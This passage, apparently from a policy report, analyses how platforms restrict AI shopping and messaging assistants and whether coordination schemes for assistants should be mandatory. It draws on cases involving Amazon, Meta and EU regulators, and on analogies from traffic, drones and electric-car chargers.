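People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The argument behind that phrase has three premises: customers accepted the terms, they could have refused, and they can leave whenever they like. If all three are true, Amazon has a fair claim to hold its customers to its rule against unauthorised agents.

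Customers formally accepted the terms by clicking a button or continuing to use the site, but few people read such terms, and companies change them. Someone who opened an account in 2010 probably wasn't thinking about AI assistants, and her continued use is weak evidence that she accepts a clause she has never seen. The notice helps by telling her about the rule, but if she then keeps shopping by hand, that may show only that she needs the goods.

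In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman worries about websites putting up more contractual barriers of this kind, which could get people into legal trouble unless they checked every site's conditions before visiting. He accepts that site owners need some power to refuse visitors, because some are hostile, but he expects owners to claim more of that power than they need.

The premise that customers could have refused is fairly strong in Amazon's case. A customer who dislikes the rule can buy elsewhere, such as from shops that use Shopify, which has confirmed that Muse will be able to complete purchases through its software. She can also keep shopping on Amazon herself, without an assistant. Refusing WhatsApp is much harder if her family and her child's school both use it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that users put up with platforms because they have no reasonable alternative, but concede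 that most people don't find the rules hard to follow.

The philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that staying means consenting. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. Leaving a shop is easy by comparison, but leaving an assistant may become harder over time, because it learns its user's habits and a new one would have to start again. Suppose a rival would save a user five minutes a week, but she would first have to spend ten hours teaching it her habits. She would need 120 weeks to recover that time. A right to move her data to the new assistant could shorten this period considerably.

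Users' ability to leave is also a problem for the best argument for a dominant provider. In the example above, a user who switches to an assistant that always takes road B saves about 13 minutes a trip. If switching is easy, the provider may lose the market share that made coordination worthwhile. Coordination can last if switching is hard, but then users' staying is poor evidence that they consent to it.

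A provider might avoid this problem by being so good at everything else that people accept the slower mornings. Their consent would then be real, but the coordination would last only as long as the provider stayed ahead of its competitors.

### People who never agreed

Drivers without an assistant never accepted the provider's terms. As long as the provider only coordinates its own users, these drivers have little to complain about, since the coordination clears road B for them. But if the provider persuaded the city to reserve road B for its users, the ten outsiders' trips would go from 33 minutes to 60, and the provider couldn't justify that by citing terms that only its users had accepted.

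A platform should at least not leave outsiders worse off than they would have been without it, unless it has a reason that doesn't depend on its own profit. It should also have to give that reason to someone independent. A limit on booking queries would easily pass this test if it kept the site working for everyone, but a head start for the site's own assistant would not.

Platforms can also include businesses in a scheme without their agreement. Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys goods for Amazon customers from other companies' websites. The Paypers reports that the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon wants the same from Meta, which declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse. Amazon is consistent in that respect, but businesses that never agreed to take part still have to opt out, and a small shop may not hear about the scheme until orders arrive.

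### WhatsApp and Android

A platform can ignore its customers' complaints, but competition authorities have more power over it. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for the interface that lets businesses send and receive WhatsApp messages automatically. The new terms barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant from using the interface, but a shop could still use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Meta's own assistant stayed in WhatsApp.

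In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Meta later offered them access for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five days to restore access, according to Stan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (2026). London Mercury's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* notes that access had to be free, on the terms that applied before October 2025. Meta said it would appeal.

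The Commission published the full decision in October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the three arguments from Meta that the Commission rejected: that rival assistants could do without WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fees gave them meaningful access. The old terms will apply for up to three years while the investigation continues. The order isn't a final ruling that Meta broke the law. The Commission stepped in early because it feared irreparable harm to the market, which is so young that rivals could well disappear before a normal case ended.

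The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid such delays by giving the largest platforms duties in advance. For example, the owner of a dominant operating system must give other companies free access to the phone features that its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants on Android, where Google's assistant, Gemini, is built in. The final decision was due by late July. Such proceedings set the technical details of a duty Google already has, and don't accuse it of breaking the law. A public authority therefore helps to design the interface.

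The Act also lets the owner protect its system's security, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. This limit matters for assistants because nearly every platform that blocks them mentions security.

### Assistants that work only for their users

Kapoor and colleagues would go further and try to stop platforms from controlling people's assistants at all. They distinguish platform agents, which act in the interests of the platforms that control them, from agent advocates, which represent only their users, as a lawyer represents a client. An agent advocate might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Most real assistants would fall between these extremes. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default, because platforms already have the users and the data and can buy promising rivals.

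They propose three measures to prevent this. Governments would give the public broad access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own, since a small company that rents its model from a platform could lose access if the platform changed its plans. Open standards would let assistants identify themselves and communicate across services, and safety standards would accompany them. Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking assistants, and might require platforms to provide an interface for authorised ones.

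A company's independence from Amazon doesn't guarantee its loyalty to users. Kapoor and colleagues admit that a company selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as any platform. Perplexity says it is fighting for people's right to choose their own AI. But on 27 November 2026 two of its users sued it, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, as IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

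Loyalty doesn't solve the road problem either, because a perfectly loyal assistant takes road B every morning. Kapoor and colleagues accept that agent advocates don't deal with collective action problems, and suggest independent clearinghouses through which assistants would do business with each other. A clearinghouse would guard against fraud and collusion, and watch for harm to people outside a deal. They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would have one narrow job.

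An operator with only one narrow job can still have a great deal of power. A clearinghouse that only assigned places on road B would determine how long everyone's trip took, so it would need the same checks as any other operator.

### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Kolt and Lazar returned to the question of access a year later with Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. That paper sets out three principles:

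1. Delegation: if a user may use a service herself, she should normally be able to send an authorised assistant to use it for her.
2. Transparency: platforms should disclose which assistants they block or slow down and why, and assistants should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
3. Proportional restriction: a platform should restrict assistants only to deal with a concrete risk, and by the mildest means that will work.

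One objection to the delegation principle is that a platform may already forbid a customer to lend her account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an assistant was never going to be a customer. They see the assistant as more like a browser, and argue that it shouldn't matter to a site which browser a visitor uses.

Pattison and colleagues say an assistant should respect the limits that bind its user. That works well for reading an article or paying a bill. It works less well for scarce things like restaurant tables, because an assistant can check for one every 0.4 seconds and a person can't. People also get tired of checking, so booking sites never had to write that limit into their terms.

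A restriction is proportional, on their account, if it advances its stated aim, no milder measure would do the job, and its costs don't outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud, safety and the privacy of others can all justify one. Protecting a platform from competition can't. For the cases so far, the three principles would probably give these results:

| Restriction | Probable result |
|---|---|
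| A limit on how often an assistant may query a booking site | Acceptable, if the number fits the actual load |
| Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves | Acceptable, since the transparency principle requires it anyway |
| Amazon's block on Muse | Acceptable while Muse doesn't identify itself, and harder to justify afterwards |
| Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp | Hard to justify, since a limit on message volume would be milder |

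### Security, load and fraud

Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that it can reach their account pages and order history. In Amazon's view, an unknown third party has access to its customers' accounts. Meta replies that Muse can use a password without seeing it, that it asks the user before buying anything, and that a separate monitoring agent has to approve whatever it sends to the internet. An outside security test could settle much of this dispute. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, but that case involved a different product and was still at an early stage.

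Fraud is a stronger reason for restrictions, because a thief's program with a stolen password can look like an honest assistant if neither identifies itself. Pattison and colleagues agree, and would let platforms block assistants that don't identify themselves. For content people may read anonymously, an assistant could prove someone had authorised it without saying who.

Platforms also told Pattison and colleagues that an assistant can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would for the same query. They reply that most of the load comes from programs that collect training data for AI models, which their principles wouldn't protect. In 2025, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as assistants acting for users on the websites that the security company Cloudflare monitors. Ten million people have since downloaded Muse, so the reply may soon be outdated. A limit based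 on actual costs would still deal with the problem better than a ban.

Advertising is harder to discuss in terms of risk. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from adverts in 2025, and Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep assistants out because they "don't have eyeballs". Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising can justify blocking assistants, since the law lets people use ad blockers. They expect assistants to make small payments for content instead. Amazon could probably manage with less advertising income, but a small site that depends on adverts may not survive until those payments arrive.

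Platforms can also argue that they own their servers. American law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept this and argue for new legislation, beginning with disclosure. They think the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could already act against a platform that promises access and secretly blocks assistants.

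Disclosure would let users see that a platform had blocked their assistant, but not whether the block was necessary. Meta gave a technical reason for its WhatsApp ban, and it took a regulator with access to the evidence to reject that reason. If platforms judge their own restrictions, most will probably find them proportional.

None of the three principles determines who gets something scarce. If 300 people each send a properly identified assistant that keeps to a modest query limit, all 300 have the same claim to a seat at Sun Moon Studio, and somebody still has to choose twelve of them.

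## Should participation be mandatory?

A platform can make its rules a condition of using its site, but it can't bind a driver who never visits the site. That takes a law. A mandate is a legal duty on assistants, or on their providers, to take part in a coordination scheme. The argument for one has four premises:

1. The benefits of coordination reach people who contribute nothing to it.
2. Voluntary schemes therefore fall well short of what coordination could achieve.
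3. A legal duty would raise participation at an acceptable cost.
4. The body that imposes the duty has the right to do so.

All four have to hold for the rule in question. An assistant might reasonably have a duty to identify itself when it phones a restaurant, but no duty to let an operator choose its user's route to work.

### Where a duty would help

Drivers can benefit from a traffic scheme without taking part in it. If everyone else takes turns on road B, a driver who ignores the scheme gets to work in 30 minutes every day, while members average 45. A law requiring participation would add little for online restaurant bookings, because a booking site can turn away assistants that ignore its limits. A restaurant that takes bookings by phone has less control, because it may not know which callers are machines. That is a fair reason to require by law that machines identify themselves.

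Voluntary schemes on the road tend to collapse because each member gains by leaving. But a few large providers would coordinate their own users anyway, which reduces the benefit of a mandate. It would shorten the average trip by only 1.7 minutes with two equal providers, but by 6.7 minutes with five and about 10 minutes with ten.

Anyone who opposes a mandate on these grounds is assuming that a few providers will continue to dominate the market and that users won't switch to an assistant that always takes road B. The case for a mandate is strongest when many small providers share a resource that nobody can restrict access to, but that is also when a mandate is hardest to enforce.

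### What it would cost

One objection to mandatory participation is that an assistant would no longer work only for its user. On a morning when it is her turn to take road A, the assistant would send her that way even though road B is half an hour faster.

Professional loyalty has limits, though. A lawyer fights for her client but may not lie to the court, and an accountant may keep a client's taxes low but may not hide income. Clients can accept these limits partly because the other side's lawyer has the same ones. Users have a similar reason to accept taking turns, since a rule that binds everyone cuts their average trip from 60 minutes to 45. The rule also protects a provider that would like to coordinate but fears losing its users to a rival that doesn't.

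This reply is weaker for someone who has a hospital appointment on a morning when she is assigned road A. Her assistant should be free to argue for an exemption, as a lawyer would. It should also tell her that a rule sent her down the slower road, rather than let her think it was the best route available.

Mandatory participation can also reduce privacy, because a compulsory scheme may collect data from everybody, not just from people who chose to join. EU law already requires most drones in certain airspace to report their position and their pilot's position continuously. That is reasonable for aircraft, but the same rule for commuters would create a record of where everyone was. Some mandates, however, need hardly any data. British law requires electric-car chargers to wait a random time before they start, and each charger can generate its own delay without revealing where its owner has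 been.

Some people will escape a mandate. Anyone with a good enough computer can download an AI model and run their own assistant, so the regulator would have no provider to fine. This would do little harm to traffic. If 5% of drivers escaped and always took road B, the average trip for all drivers would rise from 45 minutes to 45.04, and if 20% did, it would rise to 45.6.

When some drivers opt out, the harm is that everyone else becomes less willing to comply. With 5% of drivers outside the scheme, each of those drivers gets to work in 31.5 minutes, while members average 45.75. Saving about 14 minutes a trip is a good reason to install software that ignores the scheme. If the law binds assistants but not drivers, a driver doesn't even need that software, because she can switch her assistant off and take road B herself.

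The best remedy is to enforce the rule at the road or the booking site, whatever software people use. A camera on road B can check whether a car has a turn that day. But this check also applies to drivers who have never had an assistant, so they need another way to claim their turns.

Mandatory participation is tolerable for rules that require assistants to identify themselves or forbid phantom bookings, because an honest assistant gives up and reveals little by complying. Requiring assistants to take turns using a road burdens their users much more.

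### Benefits nobody asked for

Suppose a mandate would work at a reasonable cost. A driver can still ask why she owes anything to a scheme she never joined.

One answer is the principle of fairness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 and John Rawls developed. Under this principle, when people restrain themselves under common rules and others benefit, those others owe them the same restraint. The outsider has a 30-minute trip on road B only because members gave up theirs, so she owes them her turn on road A. Rawls added that this duty holds only if the scheme is just and people have accepted its benefits. By the time he wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he no longer thought the principle could bind citizens in general.

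Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day each, with music and stories. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening. Otherwise, people could give you things you never asked for and then oblige you to pay for them. The outsider on road B could make the same point, since she drove there before the scheme began and never asked anybody to leave.

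The political theorist George Klosko replied that Nozick had picked a trivial benefit. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argues that people can owe a contribution without having accepted anything, under three conditions. The benefit must be worth what they contribute, practically everyone must need it for an acceptable life, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. National defence is a standard example of such a benefit.

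A reliable electricity supply probably qualifies, but a seat at Sun Moon Studio doesn't. Commuting is harder to classify, because people need to get to work but don't strictly need to get there in 45 minutes instead of 60. Klosko also includes less vital services that indispensable ones depend on, so clearing a road might qualify if ambulances use it.

The condition about fair shares matters most for the driver without an assistant. She gets nothing from the scheme and owes it nothing if the rule-setter opens road B only to members. But the argument from fairness begins to apply to her if the scheme gives her a turn like everyone else.

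Klosko's reply works for a narrow class of essential services, but it doesn't establish who may enforce the obligation. The outsider might owe the members some restraint even if a consortium of their providers has no right to fine her. Nonprofits, consortia and platforms can run a compulsory scheme, but their power to compel outsiders has to come from a public authority that is accountable for it.

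### When nobody can leave

If participation is mandatory, unhappy users can't leave, so the operator loses the warning their departure would give. A mandate also makes the rule-setter more attractive to capture, because a company that bends the rules in its own favour gains at the expense of every user, including those who would have left.

A compulsory scheme needs more accountability than a voluntary one. The rule-setter should offer an inexpensive way to complain and independent appeals, and should publish how long each group waits, including people without assistants. A law that makes participation mandatory should have an expiry date.

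How long a mandate should last depends on how fast the technology is changing. If the mandate lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, someone has to show that it still works better than having no scheme.

The law can also preserve some choice. Under the EU's rules for drone traffic, several certified companies may offer the compulsory services in the same airspace, and a drone company can become certified to provide them for itself. A drone company can therefore leave a bad supplier, though it must still follow the common rules. Similarly, a user who distrusted one operator of a road scheme could switch to another, as long as the law fixed everyone's share of road B.

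### Rules for the middleman

Another approach is to regulate whoever runs the system and leave participation voluntary for everyone else. The EU's Data Governance Act does this for data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that hold data with others that want to use it. Nobody has to use an intermediary, but a company must notify a national authority before it starts offering such a service.

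It then has to follow rules that would suit an operator for AI assistants quite well. It must run the service through a separate legal entity, keep a log, and not use the data for its own purposes. It must give access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and its prices can't depend on whether a customer buys its other products. When it helps individuals exercise their rights over their data, it has to act in their best interest. The authority can fine a company that breaks the rules, suspend its service or, in serious cases, shut it down.

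In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making registration under this regime voluntary and reserving the label "recognised in the Union" for registered companies, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains. A June draft of the national governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the change on the grounds that compulsion created unnecessary compliance costs in a market that was still emerging. The draft would also let a company keep the service in the same legal entity as its other businesses, as long as it separated the functions.

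*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the label could come to mean very little if registration is voluntary and has weaker links to enforceable safeguards.

The change isn't law yet, and companies still have to notify until the governments and the European Parliament agree. The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once the Parliament adopts its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). A draft from two parliamentary committees also contains new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

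The cost argument has some force for a service that people can refuse, because they can look for the label and avoid companies that lack it. It is much weaker for a compulsory scheme, because the label doesn't help people who have no choice.

### Large providers only

Lawmakers also have options short of requiring everyone to participate. They could require only large providers to take part, enrol users by default and let them opt out, or reserve road B for participants. The table applies each option to the two-road example, with an assumed share of drivers outside the scheme.

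| Rule | Members' average | Outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on large providers, with 20% of drivers outside | 48 min | 36 min |
| Enrolment by default, with 40% opting out | 51 min | 42 min |
| Road B reserved for members, with 10% outside | 43 min | 60 min |

Exempting small providers makes sense when much of the cost of complying is fixed. If connecting to the scheme costs $500,000 a year, a provider with 8 million users pays about 6 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $50 per user. Large providers are also easier for a regulator to find and inspect.

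In traffic routing, however, the exemption gives users a reason to leave the large providers, because a small provider's users get to work 12 minutes sooner. It also gives a provider just below the threshold a reason to stop growing. The exemption works better for duties that don't put a provider's users at a disadvantage, such as publishing how its assistants choose between restaurants.

### Ten minutes at the charger

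Britain uses a default with an opt-out for electric-car chargers. Many drivers set their cars to start charging when a cheap night rate begins. If 100,000 cars that each draw 7 kilowatts all start in the same second, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) therefore require chargers to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes. Spread over that period, the same cars would start at about 167 a second, and demand would rise by a little over one megawatt each second. The delay also applies when a charger is about to raise or lower its power. Chargers must be able to wait up to 30 minutes, and the maximum delay must be remotely adjustable.

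The owner can cancel the delay each time, and a user who isn't the owner can override it. The delay doesn't apply if the charger has already had an equivalent one, or while it provides certain services that adjust its demand to help balance the grid. The regulations also cover default charging hours and define peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays.

According to the official guidance to *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), the duty falls on those who sell the chargers, so drivers have nothing to join. The rules came into force in June 2022, except for the security requirements, which followed in December.

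The opt-out does little harm because hardly anyone has a reason to use it. The average wait is five minutes, and a car that charges overnight will be parked until morning anyway. Opting out of a full road scheme, by contrast, would save a driver 15 minutes a trip. Defaults also work partly because people don't bother to change their settings, but an assistant asked to get its user to work as fast as possible could opt out immediately. The 40% in the table may well be optimistic.

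### Airspace for those who take part

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) lets member states designate airspace where drones may fly only if they use four traffic services. These services identify each drone, tell its operator about local restrictions, authorise each flight and report other traffic nearby. The rules exempt model aircraft clubs and many drones under 250 grams, so some hobbyists don't have to join a system meant for delivery fleets.

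Before each flight, the drone's operator submits a request to its service provider, which accepts it if the planned route doesn't cross another authorised flight at the same time. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority. Otherwise the rule is first come, first served.

This is an allocation rule written into law, and its advantage is that nobody has to judge whose delivery matters more. It would work less well for restaurant tables, because it rewards the assistant that makes the most requests.

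Drone companies around Dallas at first largely wrote their own arrangement for coordinating flights. They share their planned routes so that their software can keep the flights apart. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed two of them, Wing and Zipline, to make deliveries in the same airspace beyond their pilots' sight. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since there were few of them and a collision would hurt both sides. They also needed the FAA's permission for these flights, so the arrangement never depended on goodwill alone.

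The FAA proposed national drone rules in August 2025. Companies that provide services such as keeping planned flights apart would need certification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* describes connecting to a certified provider as mandatory. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, stresses that companies could get approval to provide the services themselves instead of using an outside supplier. Both descriptions fit a system much like the EU's, in which a company has to use an approved service but may run its own.

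The FAA's Part 108 drone rule still wasn't final in early December 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final version would be very close to the proposal and that the department didn't want to protect incumbents. Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* predicts that the rule will help incumbents anyway, because the cost of complying may push small operators onto large companies' platforms or out of the market.

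The proposal would also affect people who don't use drones. According to AVweb, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, except near airports, in busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A pilot whose old plane lacks the equipment would lose a right of way she has today, much as the driver without an assistant loses road B when the rule-setter reserves it for members.

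The road scheme could avoid this by reserving places for outsiders too. If 10 of the 100 drivers have no assistant, the operator can hold 5 of road B's 50 daily places for them and let them book by phone. Everyone then averages 45 minutes.

### A price for road B

A charge can split the traffic evenly without any members at all. Suppose drivers on road B pay a charge worth 30 minutes of their time. They will keep moving to B until it costs them the same as road A, where x is again the share of drivers on B:

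60x + 30 = 60, so x = ½.

The charge matches the harm that an extra driver does, since she costs the people already on B 30 minutes in all.

Charging for the faster road also removes the conflict over loyalty. An assistant that cares only about its own user will still choose road A when the faster trip isn't worth the price to her. The charge works regardless of who built the assistant, and even if the driver doesn't have one, as long as a camera can read her number plate.

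The charge alone, however, doesn't make drivers better off. A driver on B spends 30 minutes on the road and pays a charge worth another 30 to her, so she is no better off than she was in the jam. A driver on A still needs 60 minutes. The entire benefit is the revenue. If everyone values an hour at $15, the charge is $7.50 and 50 drivers pay $375 a day. If the city shares that equally among all 100 drivers, each gets $3.75, which is worth 15 minutes. If it spends the money on something the drivers don't value, they gain nothing.

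People value their time differently. Suppose half the drivers would pay $10 to save an hour and the other half would pay $30. With a charge of $7.50, the first group always takes road A and the second always takes road B. The table shows each driver's daily gain relative to the original jam.

| | Would pay $10 an hour | Would pay $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, and the city keeps the money | $0 | $7.50 |
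| Charge, and all drivers share the money | $3.75 | $11.25 |
| Taking turns, with no charge | $2.50 | $7.50 |

If the charge is refunded equally, both groups do better than they would by taking turns. That is a strong argument for a charge, but it depends on the refund and measures everything in money. A cleaner may offer only $10 to save an hour because she earns little, even if she could lose her job for arriving late. Under the charge she spends an hour on road A every morning, while taking turns would give her the fast road half the time.

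Assistants might also respond to a new price all at once. Halfway through the commuting game, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times. The next morning, 96 to 100% of the agents chose the emptier road, so the jam moved there. Travel times fell over the following rounds. That game had two identical roads and no prices, so it is only weak evidence about charges, but a city would be wise to change its charge in small steps.

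Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006. Traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth. Most of the city's residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but they narrowly voted to keep it. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and a majority there voted against it. The charge returned permanently in 2007, and commuters from those municipalities have had to pay it too.

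## Dividing the work between rule-setters

Sweden's parliament sets Stockholm's congestion charge by law, because it is legally a national tax. A state agency collects the money, and drivers can dispute a bill in an administrative court. A coordination scheme for AI assistants could also have different bodies write the rules, run the scheme, enforce the rules and settle disputes, and these bodies wouldn't all have to be public. For example, a utility commission could decide how to share out road B, and a nonprofit could keep the daily list. A consortium could design the messages that carry the list to each assistant, and a dominant platform could make its own assistant obey them.

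Dividing the work can also protect privacy. An operator that gives priority to urgent trips normally has to know why people are travelling. But if a separate office checks a traveller's hospital letter and issues a pass for one morning, the operator sees only a valid pass. Neither has a full record of the appointment and the trip unless they share what they know.

### Four ways to fill road B

Suppose that each morning a city admits 50 of the 100 drivers to road B, where the trip takes 30 minutes instead of 60, and lets a single body choose them. Ten of the drivers have no assistant. The table shows four rules that body might adopt.

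| Who gets the 50 places | Average trip for those the rule favours | Average trip for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers | 30 min (50 drivers) | 60 min (50 drivers) |
| Each provider's users, by market share | 43.3 min (90 drivers) | 60 min (10 drivers) |
| Everyone in turn, or by lottery | 45 min (all 100) | – |
| Ten drivers with a certified need, then everyone else in turn | 30 min (10 drivers) | 46.7 min (90 drivers) |

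The average across all 100 drivers is 45 minutes in every row. The pairings of bodies and rules below illustrate what each body might plausibly choose, not what any of them has done.

A dominant platform would probably sell the places. At $7.50 a trip, the price in the road-charge example, 50 subscribers would pay it $7,500 over 20 working days. A driver who can't afford a subscription could complain to the platform or to a competition authority, but a high price is often legal. Her best chance might be to ask the city why it gave the platform control of the road.

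A consortium might divide the places by market share, because no member would then get less than its current share. The providers' users would have five places for every nine users. A new company with no market share could sue under competition law. The ten drivers without assistants would have no vote in the consortium and no contract with any of its members, so they too would have to go to the city.

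A nonprofit would be more likely to choose a rota or a lottery, since both treat all drivers alike and need little information about them. Over 20 working days, a rota gives every driver ten fast mornings, while a lottery leaves about 2 drivers in 100 with five or fewer. Someone who misses a hospital appointment could go to the nonprofit's appeals panel, but the operator followed the rule, so she will lose if that is all the panel checks.

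A utility commission has to defend its rule in public, and priority for a hospital patient is easy to defend. With ten certified drivers a morning, everyone else's average trip would be only 1 minute 40 seconds longer than under a rota. With 30, the other 70 drivers would average 51.4 minutes, and with 50 there would be no places left for them. People would therefore argue about how to define need. A nurse on an early shift could ask at a public hearing for her job to count, and go to court if the commission ignored her evidence.

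Any of these bodies could choose differently. A nonprofit that gets most of its fees from one provider might come to favour allocating places by market share, and a commission might let drivers pay for them. Two bodies could also combine their rules. If the commission reserved only ten places for certified need, the nonprofit could rotate the other forty, and a rise in claims of need would not push everyone else off road B.

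### Navigation companies and road authorities

In the European project SOCRATES 2.0, public authorities and private companies tried dividing this kind of work on real roads. They ran pilots in Amsterdam, Antwerp, Copenhagen and Munich and finished in 2021. NDW's *SOCRATES 2.0* lists partners including the Dutch road authority Rijkswaterstaat, the Flemish government, BMW, and the navigation companies TomTom and Be-Mobile.

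The problem in Amsterdam resembled the one with the two roads. Navigation companies usually start rerouting drivers once a jam has formed. *Optimising Network Traffic Flow with Cooperative Traffic Management in the Amsterdam Region* (Huisken, Pepikj and colleagues, 2020) explains that starting while traffic is still flowing would be better, but conflicts with the companies' short-term goals. The first drivers to turn off would be leaving a road that still looked fine.

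The partners defined three levels of cooperation: exchanging data, working from a shared picture of traffic, and coordinating what they did about it. The third level needed four intermediary roles, which SOCRATES2.0's *Distribution of roles* assigns to these organisations in Amsterdam:

| Role | Task | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy Table | Agree on common goals and on which measures to use | The partners, in meetings that NDW and the company MAPtm organised |
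| Network Monitor | Combine public and private data into one picture of traffic | NDW, the Dutch road authorities' data organisation |
| Network Manager | Spot problems and send out requests automatically | Rijkswaterstaat and the company Technolution |
| Assessor | Measure the results and check that partners kept to the agreement | MAPtm |

These roles cover writing, operating and part of judging, but nobody could compel a driver or a navigation company. The Network Manager could ask the companies to keep traffic off a stretch of road or send it along a particular route, but each company decided which users to tell. Be-Mobile offered a detour only if it added less than 15 minutes, and drivers could ignore it. Operators in the public traffic centres could discard requests too.

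The Assessor collected weekly reports from the companies, including information they didn't want competitors to see, and the partners discussed its findings every month. *Assessor* (Rodrigues, Huisken and colleagues, 2021), co-written by people who worked for MAPtm, describes the role as an independent, trusted third party. However, MAPtm also helped organise the meetings that set the goals it measured. That may be harmless in a trial, but a permanent scheme should keep the two jobs apart.

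The clearest numbers come from Antwerp, where drivers heading for the crowded Kennedy tunnel could get a free pass through a toll tunnel instead. According to Be-Mobile, which ran the service, it offered a pass in 78% of eligible cases. Drivers accepted 88% of the offers, and 69% of those who accepted then avoided the Kennedy tunnel. Together, these rates mean that about 47% of the targeted drivers accepted a pass and avoided the tunnel. The service reached almost 8,000 people, and Be-Mobile calculates that reaching 5% of the tunnel's traffic would divert about 2.5% of it. Some of these drivers might have changed tunnels anyway. They also got a free pass in return, unlike a driver who takes road A because it is their turn.

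The pandemic disrupted the Amsterdam pilot, and in November 2020 Huisken and colleagues still had too little data to judge the pilot's effect on traffic. The number of participants across the project is also uncertain. NDW gives 9,000, while ERTICO, a European transport-technology network, gives more than 20,000. In a computer model of Milan's ring road, *Impact of stakeholder cooperation for centralized route guidance* found that close cooperation and greater compliance reduced delays. In practice, it is difficult to get companies and drivers to behave as they do in the model.

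### Detours that nobody passed on

The Dutch authorities continued the work in a project called VM-IVRA, partly with money left over from the Amsterdam trials (Praktijkproef Amsterdam, 2021). They sent traffic information to three companies, including Be-Mobile, and hoped the companies would pass it on to drivers. In *Evaluatie proof of concept VM-IVRA*, Groenendijk, Visser and de Kievit (2022) found that whether the companies did so depended heavily on what drivers were being asked to do.

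The companies readily passed on information about low-emission zones, which reached an average of more than two million road users a month. But they did not pass on the authorities' planned detours, which often added more time or distance to an individual driver's trip than the companies thought acceptable. When drivers did get advice to take another route, almost 40% followed it during the Dutch Grand Prix, compared with 20 to 40% in SOCRATES 2.0.

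The companies saw diverting drivers as a service the authorities would probably have to pay for, but nobody had worked out the terms. One official was pleased with the cooperation but not yet enthusiastic about its effect on the road. The low-emission information resembles an interface rule, which helps the user whose app adopts it. A detour is more like an allocation rule, and goodwill wasn't enough to get the companies to apply one.

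A related Dutch programme planned two further trials, one to keep drivers off shortcuts through towns and the other to improve air quality. *Slim Sturen Vervolg* (de Jong and Martens, 2023) reports that the organisers dropped both after consulting companies, because they thought success unlikely. The companies had warned that navigation firms would need convincing, since the best route for one driver may not be the best for everyone, and that drivers follow fixed habits on 95% of trips.

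### Rules that need a regulator's approval

American stock exchanges write many of their own rules, as a consortium does, but a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises them and has real power over them. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, so it must make rules for the brokers who trade on it and discipline those who break them.

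To change a rule, an exchange must file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and may approve it only if it is consistent with the Act. Among other things, an exchange's rules must protect investors and the public interest, must not discriminate unfairly between brokers or customers, and must not restrict competition unnecessarily. Some changes, including most fee changes, take effect as soon as the exchange files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite an exchange's rules and hear appeals from brokers the exchange has punished.

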